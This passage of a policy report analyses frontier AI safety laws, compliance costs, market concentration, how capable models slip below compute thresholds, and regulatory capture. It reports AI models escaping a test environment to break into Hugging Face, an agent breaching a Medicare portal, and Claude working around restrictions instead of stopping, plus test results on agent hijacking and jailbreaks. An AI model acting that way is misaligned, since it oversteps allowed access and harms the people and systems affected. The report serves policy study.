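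Both figures go back to a study that the European Commission ordered before it proposed the Act. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe*, imagined a typical AI system that cost €170,000 to develop. They then added up what the planned rules for "high-risk" systems would require:

| Requirement | Estimated cost |
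|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is 17% of €170,000. High-risk systems are those used for purposes such as hiring, lending and medical devices, which the study assumed were a small minority of all AI systems. The 17% is also for a developer that would otherwise do none of these things. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (Laurer, Renda and Yeung, 2021) made both points after commentators had applied the percentage to all European spending on AI.

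The €400,000 comes mostly from another part of the same study. A company that sells high-risk systems needs a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. The study estimated that a company without one would spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting one up and about €71,000 a year maintaining it. The upper setup estimate plus one year of maintenance comes to roughly €400,000.

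In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, Mueller (2021) warned that a small business with a turnover of €10 million could lose 40% of its profit to compliance costs. The paper was published by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act. Such a loss would be a serious burden, but the cost is per company, not per system, and a firm that makes five high-risk products needs only one quality management system. Many medical device makers already have one because other laws require it.

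Neither figure measures duties on frontier models. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers added those rules in negotiations after the study was finished. Applying the percentage to a frontier model would also be a mistake, because the costs don't grow in proportion to the training budget. Seventeen per cent of a $70 million training run is about $12 million, but €29,277 is less than 0.1% of that budget, and even €400,000 is less than 1%.

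### What a delayed release costs

The largest burden of a safety duty may be delay. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said its own stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases. None of the American laws makes a developer wait for permission. But SB 53 holds large developers to their published frameworks, so a company that has promised to finish certain tests before a release can't quietly skip them when a competitor is about to launch.

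Suppose two developers each release a model two months late. The first is the mid-sized developer from the table, which has no other product and spends $28 million a month, so it needs another $56 million from investors before it earns anything. The second is the frontier laboratory, whose old model still brings in $139 million a month. If the new model would have raised sales by 20%, the laboratory also loses about $56 million. That amount is 17% of the mid-sized developer's annual AI budget and 1.7% of the laboratory's.

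Each is also much larger than the cost of compliance. For the mid-sized developer, a two-month delay costs as much as 22 years of the paperwork, audits and fees in the table.

Small drug companies survive far longer delays, partly because a patent protects the drug once it reaches the market. An AI model has no such protection and is soon outdated. If a model sells well for only six months before better ones replace it, a two-month delay can take up a third of that time, unless competing models are delayed too.

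Delay therefore favours companies with cash and an existing product, as long as everyone has to wait. If a tiered law's strictest duties slow only the leading companies, a challenger in the lower tier can release its model at once and use the extra weeks to catch up. I think this is the best reply to the claim that delay entrenches incumbents, but it raises a safety concern, because the companies that gain time are those whose models had to undergo the least testing.

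The reply is weaker when a challenger moves up a tier. The challenger then needs an auditor, perhaps for the first time, and good auditors will be scarce at the start. An auditor with one free month might well prefer a large client that will come back every year.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could also delay a model directly. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one another 90, and the Secretary of Commerce could renew the final order only with a new finding. If the mid-sized developer lost all 135 days, it would spend $123 million while it waited. If the chance of this were 1% a year, the expected annual cost would be $1.2 million, about half of the developer's compliance bill. The actual chance should be far lower for a careful developer, since a final order would require a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and the Secretary would have to justify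 the order at a hearing.

### What happened after the GDPR

The closest precedent in the digital economy is Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data and to keep that data secure. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Small companies get some relief from record-keeping, but the main duties apply regardless of size.

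Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked which vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used for tasks such as advertising and measuring traffic. Soon after the GDPR took effect, the websites were using 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and concentration among vendors rose by 17%. Google and Facebook gained relative to other vendors.

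A website can be held responsible for what its vendors do with visitors' data, so it has a reason to choose a supplier with a large legal department. A hospital buying an AI product may think the same way, and a start-up could lose the sale even if the safety law exempts it. However, the overall effects on vendor numbers and concentration had faded by the end of 2018, persisting only among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely. The study counts the websites that use each vendor, not the vendors' revenue, so it can't show how much money moved to the largest firms.

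The losses among phone apps were larger. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that the GDPR drove about a third of the available apps out of the store and halved the number of new ones.

Many of the apps that disappeared had hardly any users, so consumers lost much less than a third of what they valued at the time. The fall in new apps matters more. Nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed, so if entry falls by half, some future successes are lost along with the failures. The main weakness of this evidence is that it lacks a good comparison group, because the GDPR affected the whole store at once and Google was changing its own rules for apps in the same period.

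The entry model fits apps well. A hobbyist might make an app for $5,000, so even $1,000 of legal work raises the cost of entry by 20%. The mid-sized AI developer's costs would have to rise by $67 million a year for the same percentage increase.

In *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, Frey and Presidente (2022) used company accounts to compare firms in 61 countries and 34 industries by how much their industry sold to the EU. The more exposed companies lost about 8% of their profits and 2% of their sales. Small technology companies lost nearly twice as much profit as the average, while the largest ones showed no comparable loss. This supports the entrenchment argument more directly than the app study does. But Frey and Presidente inferred each firm's exposure from its country and industry, and the lower profits could reflect both compliance costs and lost income from personal data, some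 of which the law was meant to stop.

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) used a large cloud-computing company's records to compare European firms with similar American ones. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms were storing 26% less data and doing 15% less processing. The researchers estimated that firms behaved as if the law had made data 20% more expensive on average. Production costs rose by much less, since data is only one input. If a firm spends a fifth of its information budget on data, a 20% increase in its price raises the whole budget by 4%. The records don't cover firms that never started or those that used other providers.

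The GDPR shows the risks of broad rules. It applied to millions of firms that had spent very little to enter their markets, and it raised the cost of using personal data, which they did every day. A frontier safety framework applies to a handful of companies and costs the same however many customers they serve. Studies of the GDPR are therefore a better guide to California's rules on automated decisions, or to the EU's rules for high-risk systems, than to SB 53.

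### Chips, capital, data and distribution

Frontier AI was concentrated before any of these laws took effect, so the laws can't have created the concentration, though they may preserve it. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that a small number of large technology companies dominated the market, and it blamed the high cost of developing AI systems.

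Chips are the most obvious obstacle. Belfield points out that many steps in the supply chain for advanced AI chips have only one to three companies, while each of the nuclear goods that governments control has between six and 59 manufacturers. A laboratory that can't get enough chips can't train a competitive model, even if its compliance costs are low. If computing power takes up 60% of the mid-sized developer's budget, a 10% fall in its price would save $20 million a year, eight times what the developer spends on compliance.

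Raising capital is a related problem, though Belfield probably overstates it in writing that no start-up could raise the money for future training runs. xAI was valued at $18 billion in early 2024, less than a year after its launch, and by mid-2025 it was one of only two developers publicly known to meet both of the tests then in SB 53. Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion in 2025 before it had released a product. Both companies had famous founders, Elon Musk and OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, and investors are unlikely to put that much money into many other start-ups.

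The money also tends to come from companies a challenger might one day compete with. In a January 2025 staff report on partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, the Federal Trade Commission found that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had invested more than $20 billion in OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements required the developers to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services, and the staff warned that this could make it harder to switch providers.

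Developers could once copy data from the internet almost for free, but owners now charge for some of the best of it. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google had agreed to pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year. That licence costs 24 times as much as the mid-sized developer's entire compliance bill. Established companies also learn from their existing users' questions and corrections, which a newcomer can't buy.

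An AI product also has to reach customers. Google can put its assistant on Android phones and Microsoft can add one to Word, while a start-up has to persuade people to look for its product. A federal court found in 2024 that Google had paid $26.3 billion in one year to be the default search engine on other companies' devices and browsers. The next year the judge barred Google from making exclusive deals for search, and also for its AI assistant, Gemini, so that it couldn't use the same method again. Google may still pay for non-exclusive placement, and few challengers could match its offer.

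## How capable AI systems come to fall below the thresholds

The need for chips, capital and customers limits how many companies can compete with the leading laboratories. But a developer can build a dangerous system without customers, and perhaps without the most computing power. Several kinds of capable system fall outside some or all of the heavier duties.

### Laboratories with capital but no sales

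Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024 to develop an AI system far more capable than people, without releasing less capable products first. By July 2026 it had raised more than $7 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia’s Vera Rubin platform* (2026). Nvidia then agreed to invest a reported $5 billion. The deal should increase SSI's computing power tenfold within a year, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), though SSI had no revenue and no plans to sell AI products soon.

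SSI's research is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it has started to train a model above 10^26 operations. It can certainly afford to. At the mid-2024 price of about $70 million for a run of that size, $1 billion would pay for a run 14 times as large. SSI would then be in the lowest tier of both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, like the earlier hypothetical company with no sales. (Interest might lift it over the federal bill's $50 million revenue test. A company with $5 billion in the bank earns $200 million a year at 4%, if regulators count that as revenue.)

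The lowest tier requires little of such a company. Developers must publish a transparency report only when they release a model, so SSI could work for years without publishing one. Neither law would make it assess the risks of using its models internally, even though it would be using them only internally. SSI would still have to report serious incidents.

The federal gap would close quickly once the laboratory began selling products. With sales of $100 million a month, it would pass the $50 million test in about two weeks. SB 53, however, uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a laboratory that launched its first product in February 2027 and earned $5 billion by December would not reach the upper tier until January 2028. This timing may soon matter for SSI, which could be about to unveil its first product, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language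 model* (2026).

Thinking Machines Lab is a less extreme case. It released its first model in July 2026, according to 卜's *前OpenAI首席科学家获英伟达"重仓"，安全超级智能迎来算力飞跃*. As a private company, it doesn't have to publish its revenue, so outsiders can't easily check which tier it belongs to.

Z.ai, a Beijing developer listed in Hong Kong, publishes its revenue. It earned $105 million in 2025, and investors valued it at about $65 billion in July 2026, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022. If it keeps doubling, Z.ai will earn more than $500 million in 2028 and could enter California's upper tier in January 2029. It has already passed the federal revenue test, with about $184 million over three years, so only the spending test might keep it out of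 the middle tier.

Few companies can raise billions of dollars before they sell much, so this gap covers few firms. It is larger when measured by computing power, because any one of these firms might train a model as large as the leaders'.

### How fast abilities drift below a compute threshold

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training compute. Suppose they first reach an ability with C₀ operations, and the compute it requires falls by a factor of g each year. After t years it takes C₀/gᵗ operations, which drops below a threshold T when

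t = ln(C₀/T) / ln(g)

The answer depends heavily on g, and estimates vary widely. A 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues put g at 3, considering only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. Ho now considers that too low. Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI in February 2026, gives a best guess of about 10 for all stages of training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The table applies these figures to an ability that first took 5 × 10^26 operations.

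| Yearly fall in compute, g | Source | Time to drop below 10^26 | Time to drop below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low end of Ho's range | 2.3 years | 5.6 years |
| 3 | 2024 study, pre-training only | 1.5 years | 3.6 years |
| 10 | Ho's best guess | 0.7 years | 1.7 years |
| 50 | High end of Ho's range | 0.4 years | 1.0 years |

In about eight months, on the best guess, a developer could match today's frontier without crossing the American threshold. Doing so under the European threshold, which is a tenth as high, would take one year longer at that rate, or about two years longer if g is 3.

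Some estimates are higher still. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the model that has reached each level of ability with the least training compute, and estimates a factor of about 60 per year. At the low end, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates, all between about 3 and 4 per year. One comes from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025), which found that the price of a given test result falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, or about 3 after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition. But that is the price of using a model, which can fall even if the compute needed to train one does not.

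All the estimates of g are based on limited data. Developers seldom publish their training compute, and a model can do well on a test because its developer prepared it for that test. If efficiency grew 10-fold a year, training would have become a million times more efficient in the six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek's V3. Ho finds this hard to reconcile with the similarity of the two designs, and suggests that much of the gain came from better training data. Some improvements also save more compute at larger scales. In one experiment, a newer design was 6 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A small laboratory's gains from new methods may therefore be smaller than the averages.

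DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, shows both the drift and the difficulty of measuring it. It used about 4 × 10^24 operations, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1, which may have used 4 × 10^25. R1 was below the European threshold, and even o1 was probably below the American one. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 four months earlier, so a direct comparison of the two models would put g at 1,000. But that figure reflects imitation and a guess about o1's compute as well as better methods, so it isn't a sound basis for a forecast.

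Training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At that rate, if this year's largest run uses 5 × 10^26 operations, next year's will use 2.5 × 10^27. If g is 10, the ability of next year's largest model will take 1.4 years to drop below the American threshold, compared with 0.7 years for this year's. Models below a fixed threshold therefore fall further behind the frontier, although they become more capable every year.

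That is more reassuring for some dangers than for others. In cybersecurity, defenders with newer models may be able to stop attackers with older ones, but instructions that would help someone make a biological weapon remain dangerous even after better models appear.

A fixed threshold also reaches smaller budgets over time. Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If training costs fell correspondingly, the training run that cost $70 million in mid-2024 would cost about $26 million today. The threshold therefore covers cheaper projects each year while missing increasingly capable models, which strengthens both fears about proportionate laws. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by rule, but Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists no power to lower them.

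### Models built from other models

A developer can also save compute through distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger model's answers. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute.

The arithmetic shows why this matters for a threshold. A developer that trains a model with 32 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens of a larger model's output uses

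6 × (32 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 operations

on top of the smaller model's original training. That is about 1/130,000 of the American threshold. The usual way of counting leaves out the compute that went into the teacher.

The savings have limits. On a graduate-level science test where guessing would score about 25%, R1 scored 71.5%. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on R1's output scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Epoch AI concludes, from evidence it calls patchy, that distillation can cut the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The saving can be much larger if the developer wants only one narrow skill. A fivefold saving would bring a model from 5 × 10^26 operations down to the American threshold, without an eight-month wait for better methods.

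Distillation also depends on access to the teacher model. A leading laboratory can keep its strongest model private or offer it only to chosen customers. Even after distillation, the developer may still need a lot of trial-and-error training to teach the student model to work as an agent.

How much developers rely on training on other models' outputs is disputed. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on Claude's outputs. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made a similar accusation against Moonshot. Moonshot's Kimi K3 later did well on general tests and poorly on cyberattack tests, which The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* treats as support for the accusation. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that copying explains little of K3's success and that Moonshot mostly carried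 out known methods well. Uneven results are consistent with either explanation, since a developer may have put less effort into cyberattacks.

Companies can instead start from another developer's weights. In November 2026 the American company Cognition announced a coding model that it had made by further training one of Moonshot's open-weight models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Models & labs*. Under SB 53, the original training run counts towards a modified model's total, so if the base model took more than 10^26 operations, the modified version would be a frontier model too.

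But a company that modifies a frontier model might not be a frontier developer. The definition that the California Department of Technology reproduces covers a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power on the model. A company that adds a little training to somebody else's frontier model doesn't meet this definition, so it would have no duties even though the modified model would count as a frontier model. The FRONTIER Act might treat the same company differently, depending on how officials define a "substantial modification".

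Most modified models are ordinary products, such as coding tools. Requiring every company that adapts a model to write a safety framework would burden the start-ups that proportionate laws try to spare. The gap in coverage matters when further training removes the original model's safeguards or adds a dangerous skill.

### Open-weight models from China

Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) noted in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that DeepSeek's latest models at the time fell below SB 53's compute threshold. It's less clear whether newer Chinese models do, such as Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026 and whose weights it later published (TechInformed, *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*).

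K3's abilities are better documented than its training. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test by the British and American institutes. One part was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no active defenders, and the testers gave K3 initial access, so a real company would be harder to attack.

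K3 did worse on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. In 41 tasks, it never achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best models achieved it in about 20 tasks.

A lower threshold would do little about such models. The FRONTIER Act covers any company "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", so in principle it could apply to Moonshot. But American officials would find it hard to inspect a laboratory in Beijing, and they couldn't recall weights that thousands of people had already downloaded. Removing every exemption for small American firms would not solve these enforcement problems.

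These models also give less reason to fear entrenchment. The chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told reporters that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less than frontier models and are good enough for many routine tasks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). A start-up that can download a strong model for free depends less on the leading laboratories, even if safety laws raise the prices those laboratories charge.

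### Models that specialise in biology

Scientists use some models trained on DNA or proteins instead of text to predict how a mutation affects a cell or to design new molecules. SB 53's definition of a foundation model requires broad training data and general-purpose output, so a model trained only on genomes may fall outside the law whatever its size.

These models are also small compared with frontier models. Evo 2, which the non-profit Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the usual formula, its training took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, which is about 2% of the American threshold and less than a quarter of the European one. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set its reporting threshold for biological models at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its threshold for other models.

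The size of this gap is harder to judge than the size of the others. A biological model gives its user a sequence or a prediction, which still takes laboratory skill to use, whereas a general model can explain each step to a beginner. Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data to make the model less useful for creating a pathogen. They did so voluntarily, and the frontier laws would not have required a less careful developer to do the same.

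### Are smaller developers less careful?

A gap in the law matters less if the developers left uncovered are careful anyway. The best test evidence comes from CAISI, which has compared Chinese models with American ones since 2025.

In its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, CAISI tested whether AI agents would obey malicious instructions hidden in material they were reading, an attack known as hijacking. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to obey as agents based on leading American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025. With a common jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards, the DeepSeek model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

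Later results were more mixed:

| Model tested in July 2026 | Better results | Worse results |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | No publicly available attack hijacked it; it refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even with a public jailbreak | It never refused to help build software exploits in ten tasks; it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | | Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on the simulated network |

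GLM-5.2 seems to have resisted hijacking much better than DeepSeek's models had less than a year earlier, even though its developer, Z.ai, had only $105 million in annual revenue. It still resisted new attacks less well than American closed models.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of a developer's size. All the weaker models were both Chinese and open-weight. CAISI also ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, while it tested the American models with the extra filters that their developers run around them. This fairly tests what somebody gets by downloading GLM-5.2, but it's a less fair test of how careful Z.ai is with its own customers, and CAISI warned that the results could differ on Z.ai's own service. Still, the download matters most for a model with public weights, because users can remove its tendency to refuse.

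Ratings of companies' practices don't closely match their size either. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven developers. Anthropic came first with a C+. Meta, which had many times Anthropic's revenue, got a D, the same grade as xAI, while Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and DeepSeek failed. Companies got credit for publishing their policies, so the grades partly measure openness about safety rather than safety itself. They also predate SB 53, which now requires the largest companies to publish much of this information.

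The largest laboratories had serious failures of their own in 2026. In July, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, found a weakness in their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (余, 2026, *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*). A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The government didn't learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

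*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes similar problems at Anthropic. During tests and internal work, Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Usually it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

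OpenAI and Anthropic had published safety frameworks and large safety teams, so their incidents count against any claim that big developers are safe and small ones aren't. But the incidents don't show whether big or small developers have more accidents, because these two companies run more agents than a small laboratory, on stronger models, and have staff who look for misbehaviour and publish what they find. A small developer with no reported incidents may have had none, or may have missed the ones it had.

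The Hugging Face break-in also happened during internal testing, where the lowest tier's duties are weakest. Under SB 53, a loss of control generally counts as an incident only if it kills or injures someone. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition, so any frontier developer would probably have to report a break-in like this one.

### Time to prepare

Supporters of high thresholds can accept that all these gaps exist and still defend the laws. They argue that dangerous abilities usually appear first at the largest laboratories, because new abilities have mostly come from the largest training runs. If those laboratories have to test for dangerous abilities and report what they find, everyone else gets some warning before smaller developers catch up. A law that covers only the largest laboratories would therefore also protect people from systems built by smaller developers.

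Events in 2026 partly fit this argument. *AISN #77* reports that the US government directed Anthropic to restrict two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their cyber abilities (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The government then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while officials assessed it, and OpenAI released it publicly on 9 July. In both cases officials learned of the danger from a leading laboratory's model, and they had time to act before most people could use it.

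The length of the lead varies with what evaluators measure. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and found that it trailed the US frontier by eight months overall, according to Digital Watch. In June, GLM-5.2 was about as capable as an American model from six months before, and in cyber tasks it matched one from four months before. The British institute puts open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder.

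Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Ten weeks later K3 came close to the American leaders on several general tests, which Axios took as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink. But in the joint British and American test, K3 was still far behind on the abilities Amodei was talking about. A lead on general tests can apparently disappear while a lead in the most dangerous skills remains, at least for a few months.

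The lead may also grow and shrink in cycles rather than follow a trend line. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a pattern in which a frontier laboratory makes a breakthrough and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and close the gap. If this is right, the warning time is longest just after a breakthrough, when defenders need it most.

Four to seven months is useful for preparing against some dangers but not others. A software company can find and fix many flaws in that time if it gets early access to the model, though hospitals and utilities may take years to update old systems. Biological defences take longer than seven months to develop. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which set a record, won approval about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome.

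The argument also assumes that the leader is in the upper tier. If SSI reached a dangerous ability first, no law would require it to have a framework for testing the model, and officials might hear about the danger only after an incident. A laboratory that keeps its best model for internal use could also shorten the warning, because rivals may be catching up with that model while outsiders still measure the lead from its last public one.

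Once a developer publishes the weights of a model with a dangerous ability, people can keep using the model as long as they have a computer that can run it. The British institute calls the growing cyber abilities of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". A few months' warning protects people from that risk only if they use the time to build defences that will still work after the lead ends.

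## Whether large AI companies shape safety rules in their own favour

AI companies took part in the negotiations that set the thresholds in these laws. A company that helps write a law may get a definition, an exemption or a weak duty that suits it, even if the law costs its rivals almost nothing. Evidence that frontier developers can comply cheaply therefore doesn't rule out this kind of influence.

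### Stigler's theory and Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists"

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation shifts towards the interests of the firms it regulates. The classic account is the economist George Stigler's 1971 article *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, which treats regulation as something that industries want and politicians supply. A government can keep new firms out of a market, which companies usually can't do by themselves. When Stigler wrote, the American airline regulator had not let in a new major airline since 1938.

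Industries tend to win fights over regulation because each company has more at stake than each customer. Suppose a rule moves $100 million a year from ten million customers to five companies. Each company gains $20 million, which pays for a lot of lobbying, while each customer loses $10 and may never notice.

Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were higher where farmers owned more trucks, and lower where railways carried freight over short distances and so competed with trucks more directly. Road quality didn't fully explain the pattern.

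Bruce Yandle, another economist, added moral campaigners to this explanation in 1983. When a town bans Sunday sales of alcohol, Baptists support the ban because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support it because they can sell illegally while the shops are closed. Politicians can defend the ban on moral grounds while the bootleggers profit. The two groups don't have to cooperate, and the Baptists can be sincere.

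Metcalf applies the "Baptists and bootleggers" theory of regulation to AI in an article for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Safety campaigners are the Baptists, who want rules on moral grounds, and leading AI companies are the potential bootleggers, who would profit from them. Metcalf thinks AI is especially open to regulatory capture because the public is already frightened of it and lawmakers depend on the companies for technical advice. Established companies are also already organised politically, while future founders have nobody to speak for them.

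In Metcalf's account, competition gives large AI companies a motive to shape safety rules for their own protection. Five or six companies have taken turns at the technical frontier, about ten more are close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023.

This is a good argument for suspicion, but it doesn't identify a clause in any AI law that protects the leading companies. Metcalf warns that companies could define legal categories so that the costs fall on others, whereas the American frontier laws put the heaviest duties on the largest developers. Metcalf also acknowledges that companies may support a rule only to avoid a worse one. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a company's support for a mild law then counts as evidence of capture whether or not the law hurts its rivals.

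### What policy experts said about company influence

Capture can also produce weak rules. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues define capture as industry influence on policymakers causing a policy to go against the public interest. Under this definition, a company that lobbies for a law that serves the public interest is not engaged in capture, even if its reasons are selfish.

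Researchers held 17 interviews with experts in AI policy in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The experts worked in government, universities and think tanks, mostly in the United States. The interviewer gave them a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems policymakers work on | 15 |
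| Advocacy: taking part directly, for example by lobbying | 13 |
| Influence through academics and think tanks | 10 |
| Managing the information that policymakers receive | 9 |
| Status: the deference that policymakers show to AI companies | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Most interviewees worried that industry would get weak rules or none at all, and fewer worried about rules strict enough to keep out newcomers. Companies lobbying over the EU AI Act, for example, tried to raise the compute thresholds so that fewer models would count as advanced. High thresholds, like strict rules that keep out newcomers, can therefore result from regulatory capture.

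Most interviewees also thought that industry had not yet captured American AI policy. The interviews took place before the fight over SB 1047 and before any of the frontier laws existed, so they can't show who shaped those laws. Wei and colleagues contacted nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time, and found some interviewees through referrals. Counting the interviews that mention a channel measures how often experts noticed it, not how much it changed policy.

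Agenda-setting is the hardest channel to judge, because a company may be right about the problem. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Representative Lori Trahan wrote that Anthropic's announcement of the cyber abilities of its Mythos model had motivated her to support the bill that became the FRONTIER Act. So a company's description of its own product helped to start a federal bill. But the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, and lawmakers would have had good reason to act on that news whatever its source.

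### What companies asked for

Over the past two and a half years, incumbents have mostly opposed costly safety rules, whereas the simplest version of capture theory predicts that they would support them. The table includes a 2025 proposal in Congress for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 and RAISE | Federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
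| OpenAI | Opposed it | Asked California to accept European or federal commitments as compliance; welcomed RAISE once it was signed | Asked in 2025 for federal rules to override state ones; published its own blueprint in June 2026 |
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then gave cautious support | Endorsed SB 53; criticised an early version of RAISE as too broad, then welcomed the final law | Opposed the moratorium; published its own framework in June 2026 |
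| Google | Opposed it | Belongs to a trade group that opposed SB 53 unless amended | Lobbied for the moratorium |
| Meta | Opposed it | Belongs to the same trade group; called SB 53 a positive step after Newsom signed it | Lobbied for the moratorium |
| Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm | Opposed it | Warned that SB 53 could squeeze out start-ups and entrench the biggest companies | Favoured overriding state laws |

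SB 1047, the most demanding of the state bills, would have required outside audits and let the state sue developers over safety failures. Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, opposed it too, along with more than a hundred founders. Even Anthropic objected to what it called pre-harm enforcement, meaning penalties before anyone has been hurt. It still saw some of this in the amended bill's auditing rules, according to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024).

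OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which is evidence against the idea that large companies wanted the bill as a barrier to competitors. Their opposition is weaker evidence about whether they act selfishly, because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Most of their small rivals would have been exempt, so a selfish incumbent would have had little reason to accept the compliance costs.

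SB 53 looks more like Yandle's coalition. The California State Assembly recorded that campaign groups sponsored the bill and that Anthropic supported it alongside labour and AI safety groups. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, wanted amendments.

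Legislators made many changes that eased the law's demands on the companies it covers. They dropped the audit, cut the maximum penalty, took contractors out of the whistleblower protections, and let developers send summaries of their internal-use risks to the state confidentially instead of publishing them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, found the same pattern across the states up to June 2026, with the strictest bills failing and modest ones that mirrored what the industry already did becoming law.

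Anthropic could still gain from SB 53. It already followed the practices that the law requires, so complying would cost it little. The law would also stop a careless laboratory of similar size from saving money by skipping those practices. But this would mainly raise costs for other large developers. Anthropic's endorsement also praised the exemptions for start-ups, which suggests that it was not trying to burden them.

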